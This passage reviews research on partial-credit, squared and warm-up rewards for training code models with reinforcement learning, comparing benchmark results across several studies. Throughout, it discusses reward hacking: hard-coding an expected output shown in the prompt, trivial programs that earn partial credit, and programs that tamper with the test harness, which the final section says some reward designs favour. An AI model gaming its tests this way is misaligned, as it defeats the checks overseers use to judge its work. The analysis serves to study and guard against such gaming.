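*RefineRL* sets the reward to the square of the share of tests passed before the first failure, to discourage models from gaming the early tests. With 20 tests, passing the first earns 0.0025 and passing the last adds 0.0975, or 39 times as much.

Squaring never changes the order of the programs in a group, but it can change which of them training encourages. Suppose four programs get through 20%, 50%, 50% and 70% of the tests before failing. Without squaring, the average reward is 0.475, and the two middle programs are slightly above it. With squaring, the average is about 0.26 and the middle two earn 0.25, so training makes them less likely and only the 70% program still gets a positive advantage.

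The comparison in *RefineRL* used Qwen3-4B-2507, a newer version of Qwen3-4B, and kept the training data the same for each reward:

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Pass/fail | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Share passed before first failure | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| The same share, squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The squared reward beats pass/fail by about six points on both sets, one of the largest leads for any form of partial credit on contest problems. About two-thirds of that lead comes from giving credit for tests passed before the first failure, and squaring adds about two points. The experiment didn't include an ordinary pass-rate reward.

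The pass/fail run gained suspiciously little, 1.6 points on one set and almost nothing on the other, although pass/fail training has produced large gains elsewhere. The training data may explain this. Nearly half of the prompts ask the model to revise an earlier program, and the paper notes that successful corrections of a wrong program are rare when the prompt doesn't reveal a failed test. Such prompts will often produce groups with no full pass. With only eight programs per group and no step to replace such groups, the model would have had little to learn from under pass/fail rewards. The result is good evidence that this reward suits this data, but weaker evidence that it would beat well-run pass/fail training.

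The same data makes gaming possible. About 2,700 of the 8,700 prompts show the model a failed program and one test it failed, including the expected output. That test is also in the suite that sets the reward, so the model can hard-code the answer. If that test was the first one the program failed, the program now continues to the next failure, which raises its reward under either form of partial credit. Under pass/fail, hard-coding raises the reward only if the program passes every other test. *RefineRL* doesn't report how often its models did this.

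### Starting with the pass rate

A team can also use the two rewards one after the other. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on problems their model had never solved. They built a benchmark called DELTA, which includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions are written in a small programming language the researchers invented, so the model could not have seen it before. In the main set of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

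Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers trained it on 742 of them, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 programs per puzzle, and compared three rewards:

- With pass/fail alone, the model never improved, because no program earned anything.
- With the pass rate alone, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
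- With a warm-up on the pass rate followed by pass/fail, the share of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The trained model also solved all the held-out puzzles of the same kind. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for a long plateau followed by abrupt success.

The warm-up seems to work by raising full passes from almost nonexistent to very rare. Once a few appear, pass/fail gives each a very large advantage and ignores everything else, while the pass rate also rewards partial success. If 1% of programs pass every test, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no full pass. Those groups provide no training signal under pass/fail, but the pass rate still promotes the best-scoring failing program in each.

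These puzzles require a yes-or-no answer for each robot, so a program that rejects every robot could earn partial credit, just as one that prints NO could. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the model wrote such programs during the warm-up. Either way, the switch limits the damage, because the final reward gives them no credit.

The method did not work on a harder set of puzzles. The pass rate rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a full pass, so a second phase would have had nothing to reinforce. On an easier set, where the starting model occasionally succeeded, 100 steps of warm-up made learning faster and steadier than using pass/fail rewards from the start.

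### A zero-reward barrier that dense rewards did not break

A study from the following month appears to contradict this. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. At the start, the model never found a path. Its success rate stayed at zero with ordinary reinforcement learning, as expected, but also with two methods that reward intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers.

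"Dense reward" means different things in the two studies. Prakash and Buvanesh tested methods that score a reasoning step by having a model finish the answer several times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. If the model never succeeds, every step scores zero, so the reward is no denser than one based only on the final result. A unit-test pass rate, by contrast, can be above zero even when the model has never written a fully correct program.

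They also tried judging the steps with stronger models that could already solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then received a non-zero score, but the model still solved nothing, and its answers often turned into repeated characters. This is closer to Li and colleagues' contest results, in which the pass rate gave the model plenty of signal but did little to guide it in a useful direction.

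Changing the training problems let the model learn to solve the hard graphs with a reward only for correct answers. This happened when half of the training graphs had only five branches of five nodes. Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, and with very short branches it learned to look up the answer without searching. Mixing all three easy kinds with the hard one also worked, so a team doesn't have to guess which kind will help.

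Sun and colleagues found much the same with their puzzles. Practice on puzzles about repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the main set without a warm-up on that set, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not.

Easier problems are less open to gaming than partial credit because they provide a training signal without rewarding any program that fails. But they are hard to find. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their result carries over to code, and contest problems have no branch count that can be adjusted to make them easier.

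### Variants that made no difference

Li and colleagues tested two of these ideas on ordinary contest problems, using the R1-distilled 7B model and GRPO. The first was a weighted pass rate modelled on *MiMo*, with tests sorted into easy, medium and hard by how often models of varying ability passed them. The second used the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 steps and pass/fail for the rest.

| Training reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
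|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Weighted pass rate | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Pass rate, then pass/fail | 40.6% | 57.8% |

All four runs score about the same with one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts, the two runs that ended on pass/fail lead the others by about two points, or roughly eight of the 403 test problems. If that gap is real, finishing on pass/fail undoes whatever harm rewarding the pass rate does to the range of solutions a model can find. The warm-up would then neither help nor hurt.

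### Why the results differ

The disagreement over warm-ups probably comes from differences between the training problems. In DELTA, the puzzles are 742 versions of one task, so a method discovered on one puzzle helps with all the others. During the 450 steps before its breakthrough, the model made about 345,000 attempts at essentially the same problem. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model saw each contest problem about 14 times and made about 220 attempts at it, and many of the problems need a different approach. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a large mixed collection gives a model too few chances at any one hard problem.

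How much a warm-up helps also depends on the model's starting skill. It can make a dramatic difference only when the model starts out producing no passing solutions for pass/fail to reinforce. The contest model could already solve many of its training problems, so pass/fail gave it a usable signal from the first step.

The results on weighting conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues tested difficulty weights with no correction for crowding and no pass/fail term. In VeRPO's own comparison, that version also did no better than pass/fail on LiveCodeBench (30.28% against 30.50%). Li and colleagues also kept their weights fixed throughout training, whereas VeRPO's change as the model improves. Nobody has yet run full VeRPO in Li and colleagues' set-up.

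The largest VeRPO gains also come from a different kind of task, in which the model gets several attempts per problem. A pass/fail reward gives every draft in a sequence the same credit, while VeRPO scores each draft separately, so the model can learn which revision helped. Li and colleagues gave their models only one attempt. With one attempt, VeRPO's average gain was 1.26 points, close to the differences of a point or two that other contest experiments found in both directions.

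Baselines and tuning account for an unknown part of the rest. Wang and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, lowered VeRPO's Codeforces score from 40.44% to 38.05%, so the settings around a reward can matter about as much as the reward. Teams that propose a reward have usually put more effort into it than into the baseline. Li and colleagues were not promoting a new reward, but they used the same settings throughout, which may not have suited every reward.

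### None of these designs stops harness tampering

All of these rewards rely on the test results that the harness reports. A program that makes the harness report every test as passed gets credit for every group, receives the weight of every test and has no first failure. It also earns full marks in both phases of a two-phase run.

Some of these designs increase a tampering program's lead over an honest one. In *RefineRL*, an honest program that gets through 90% of the tests before failing scores 0.10 less than a tampering one under the unsquared reward and 0.19 less under the squared reward. VeRPO gives the most weight to tests that almost no honest program passes, and a tampering program passes all of them. A warm-up followed by pass/fail rewards also strongly amplifies a rare full pass, whether the program solved the problem or replaced the test function.

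*MiMo* reports that its model tended to game the reward on mathematics problems, and that judging code with test cases made gaming much harder. That may well be true of Xiaomi's test system, which runs separately from the model. But a reward based on test cases doesn't by itself make gaming harder, as the tampering in the runs by Wong and colleagues showed.
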